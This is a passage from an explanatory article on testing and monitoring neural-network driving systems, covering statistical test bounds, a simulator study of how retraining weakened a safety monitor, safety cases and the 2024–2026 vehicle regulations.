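|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The Synergistic Simplex experiment tested each design in ten runs with an obstacle in the lane. Ten runs can't rule out a collision rate of one in four, so the main support for that monitor is its geometric proof.

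The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Three thousand runs through one sunny bend provide almost no evidence about driving in fog. The manufacturer also has to report every attempt. If the true probability of a collision is 0.1 per cent per run, a test of 3,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of ending without one. A team that makes a trivial change after each failure and starts again has about an even chance of a clean result within 14 attempts.

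When a test injects faults, the bound applies to how the trusted side responds to the kinds of fault injected. It does not measure how often such faults occur, because the assessor decided when to cause them. The rate of harm also depends on how often the network issues dangerous commands.

One shortcut is to measure separately how often the component issues a dangerous command and how often the isolation misses one, then multiply the two rates, as in the earlier example that gave one unhandled command in ten million hours. By the 3/n rule, this takes 3,000 hours of driving without a dangerous command and 30,000 injected commands without a miss. At an hour each, the injections would take 30,000 hours. Showing the combined rate directly would take about 30 million hours of driving without a failure, a thousand times as long.

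The multiplication is valid only if the injected commands resemble the network's own mistakes and occur in similar proportions. Further training can change those proportions.

### A better network with a less effective monitor

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli called this shortcut "illusory" and tested it in the CARLA driving simulator (*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, 2022). They trained an end-to-end network by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and saved five successive versions, C1 to C5. The monitor, which stayed the same throughout, was conventional software using a lidar that the network did not have. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast objects were approaching, and triggered emergency braking if the car was getting too close.

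Each version drove 2,400 trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. It first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let it brake only in the last 2 seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the test would not have shown whether the monitor could prevent that crash.

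The table compares C2 with C5, the two versions that crashed least on their own. Crash rates are per kilometre.

| Traffic | Crashes without the monitor, C2 → C5 | Share prevented by the monitor, C2 → C5 | Crashes with the monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
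| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

C5 drove better than C2 at every level of traffic, yet the car with C5 and the monitor crashed more often than the car with C2 and the monitor. With twice as many vehicles, C5 alone had 26 per cent fewer crashes than C2 alone, but adding the monitor to both left C5 with 18 per cent more. If the monitor had still prevented the same share of crashes, the car with C5 would have averaged 0.107 crashes per kilometre instead of the actual 0.174.

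For example, suppose the monitor catches 90 per cent of the network's errors involving stopped vehicles ahead, but only 10 per cent of those involving pedestrians stepping out from the side. The table shows errors over the same distance before and after two possible rounds of training.

| | Before | Training removes easy errors | Training also adds hard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with stopped vehicles | 80 | 20 | 20 |
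| Errors with pedestrians | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Errors caught by the monitor | 74 of 100 | 20 of 40 | 21 of 50 |
| Crashes | 26 | 20 | 29 |

In the middle column, the share of errors caught falls from 74 to 50 per cent even though crashes decline, because the network has learned to avoid errors that the monitor used to catch. A falling share is therefore not a bad sign in itself. Crashes rise only when training adds errors that the monitor misses, as in the last column. Something like this must have happened between C2 and C5.

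Even a monitor with a mathematical guarantee may catch a smaller share of a network's errors after the network is retrained. The lidar detector in Perception Simplex still finds every obstacle its proof covers, whichever network is driving, but more of the retrained network's remaining errors may involve hazards outside the proof, such as a pedestrian coming from the side.

The experiment shows that further training can have this effect, but not how often, because Terrosi and colleagues studied only one network and one monitor. They don't expect their numbers to apply to real cars, and even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in normal traffic without the monitor. Training also helped overall, since the protected car crashed less with C5 than with C1 at every level of traffic.

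The method also leaves out crashes that the monitor causes. With twice the vehicles, its false alarm rate doubled from 0.4 per cent with C1 to 0.8 per cent with C5. If this rate is the share of simulation steps with a false alarm, then at ten steps a second the monitor raised one every 12.5 seconds on average with C5. In a real car, many of these would cause sudden braking, and some drivers behind would not stop in time.

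### Testing the pair again

A retrained network needs to be tested again together with its monitor, even if the monitor hasn't changed. Terrosi and colleagues reach the same conclusion and acknowledge that this takes much more work than testing the two separately. The retesting will also be frequent. According to the National Academies, systems that operate in an open world require a continuous cycle of collecting data on new objects, retraining and verifying.

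For the motorway network, the engineer can reuse the replay method. The new version drives a fixed set of trips in simulation without the monitor. The engineer then turns the monitor on and replays every run that ended in a crash. Finally, the network drives all the trips again with the monitor able to brake at any time, which reveals the crashes and delays caused by unnecessary interventions. The training team should not have access to these trips, or the network may learn to pass the test without improving elsewhere.

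The important comparison is between the number of crashes with the old and new pairs, not the shares that the monitor catches. This comparison requires many trips because a fall from 26 crashes to 20 could easily be chance, while a fall from 260 to 200 over ten times the distance would be hard to explain by chance.

Engineers will also want to train the network on the cases where the monitor overrode it, since the network may have made a mistake in each one. But this training could mainly remove errors that the monitor already catches. Terrosi and colleagues suggest studying whether training on the monitor's alerts would worsen the loss of coverage.

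A learned monitor can become out of date when the network it checks is retrained. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) trained a monitor to judge whether a road-sign classifier could be trusted in the current conditions. They added haze and blur to images and measured the classifier's accuracy at each level. The car may drive normally when accuracy is above 70 per cent, must limit its speed between 40 and 70 per cent, and must stop driving itself below 40 per cent. The conditions that fall into each range depend on the classifier, so the update process creates a new monitor whenever the classifier changes. The monitor also receives the same images as the classifier, so it should serve only as an early warning.

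After an update reaches customers, the manufacturer can't judge it by the number of overrides alone. If overrides fall from ten to five per 10,000 hours, the network may be making fewer mistakes or the monitor may be missing more of them. The manufacturer also needs a measure that doesn't depend on the monitor's decisions, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. A European Commission study, summarised on the regulatory document website GlobalAutoRegs, evaluated such measures using data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. If close approaches become more common while overrides become rarer, the monitor is probably missing hazards.

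### The safety case

A safety case connects all these results for the assessor. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, sets out what the case for a self-driving vehicle should cover. As the National Academies describe it, every safety claim needs supporting evidence and a logical explanation of why that evidence is enough. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test kilometres. The manufacturer has to justify its own targets, and an independent assessor examines the argument.

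The work under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 would supply much of the evidence in the case for the motorway network.

| Claim | Evidence | Changes that reopen the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The network cannot delay the monitor | Slowest response with everything at full load | A larger network, a new GPU driver |
| The steering torque never exceeds 3 newton-metres | Tests around each limit, like openpilot's | A change to the limiter or the steering unit |
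| The monitor prevents dangerous paths from reaching the wheels | Geometric proof, injected faults, replays of the network's own errors | A retrained network, a new sensor, weaker brakes |
| The driver can correct the remaining errors | Reaction times measured on a test track | A different warning, hands-free driving |

The last column lists what to repeat after an update. If the network is retrained but stays the same size, the engineer has to test the third claim again. The retraining may also affect the fourth claim, because the remaining errors may be harder for a driver to correct. The limiter's tests remain valid.

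A safety case can still be convincing and wrong, because its writers choose the evidence. For each claim, the assessor should ask what result would disprove it and whether anyone has looked for that result. In the C5 example, a manufacturer could truthfully have reported that the network had improved and the monitor had not changed.

### What the rules require in December 2026

A neural network that drives on motorways under a driver's supervision falls under UN Regulation 171 in countries that apply it. The regulation has been in force since September 2024. Authorities audit the manufacturer's documents, and the car is tested on a track and on public roads. The manufacturer must then monitor the system in use. The system must check that the driver is engaged and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond to its warnings. UNECE describes the regulation as technologically neutral, so the manufacturer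 can choose how to separate and monitor the network. An identification number records which software is relevant to the approval.

The EU's rules for vehicles without a supervising driver are also in force, in a version consolidated in March 2026. They cover vehicles that operate in a fixed area, follow a fixed route or park themselves. The European Commission requires manufacturers to describe the software architecture, the measures that keep the vehicle safe after a fault, and the fallback strategy. Manufacturers must also include component failures in their own tests.

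UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of Regulation 185 on 30 July, and it will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

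Under the new rules, an automated system must drive at least as well as a careful and skilled person, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring in use than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Isolation therefore becomes part of the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe. Under a late amendment proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would describe how they respond to failures, for example with a fallback, redundancy or diverse systems, and document the limits of their simulations.

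The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, supported the global regulation but objected that the draft had no clear benchmark for "sufficient" validation. The objection is reasonable, and a manufacturer can partly meet it by stating in advance which failure rate it wants to rule out and how many runs that takes. The association also questioned a requirement that cars stay still after a collision unless a road safety agent directs them to move, arguing that help may be far away. But that requirement would have prohibited the second movement of the Cruise taxi in San Francisco.

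Rules specific to end-to-end models may follow. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group identify the problems these models raise, such as the difficulty of finding the cause of a crash, and then consider amendments. In the US, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country has to start its own process for adopting the global regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

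Two other UN regulations apply to the paths on the assessor's list. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to assess cybersecurity risks, protect the vehicle against them, and detect and respond to attacks. Regulation 156, on software updates, requires manufacturers to identify how an updated system depends on other systems and whether the update affects anything that an authority has approved. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the responsible UN working party adopted amendments to both regulations, covering software identification and updates. The full forum votes on such amendments afterwards.

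European aviation guidance comes closest to describing the Simplex architecture. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist a person or work with one. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate and to monitor whether it stays within them. If the evidence leaves too much uncertainty about the component, applicants should consider another layer of protection, such as monitoring the component's output and switching to a conventional backup. The paper is not binding, and EASA began consulting on formal specifications in November 2025, so applicants should agree with the agency on which text applies before starting the safety case.
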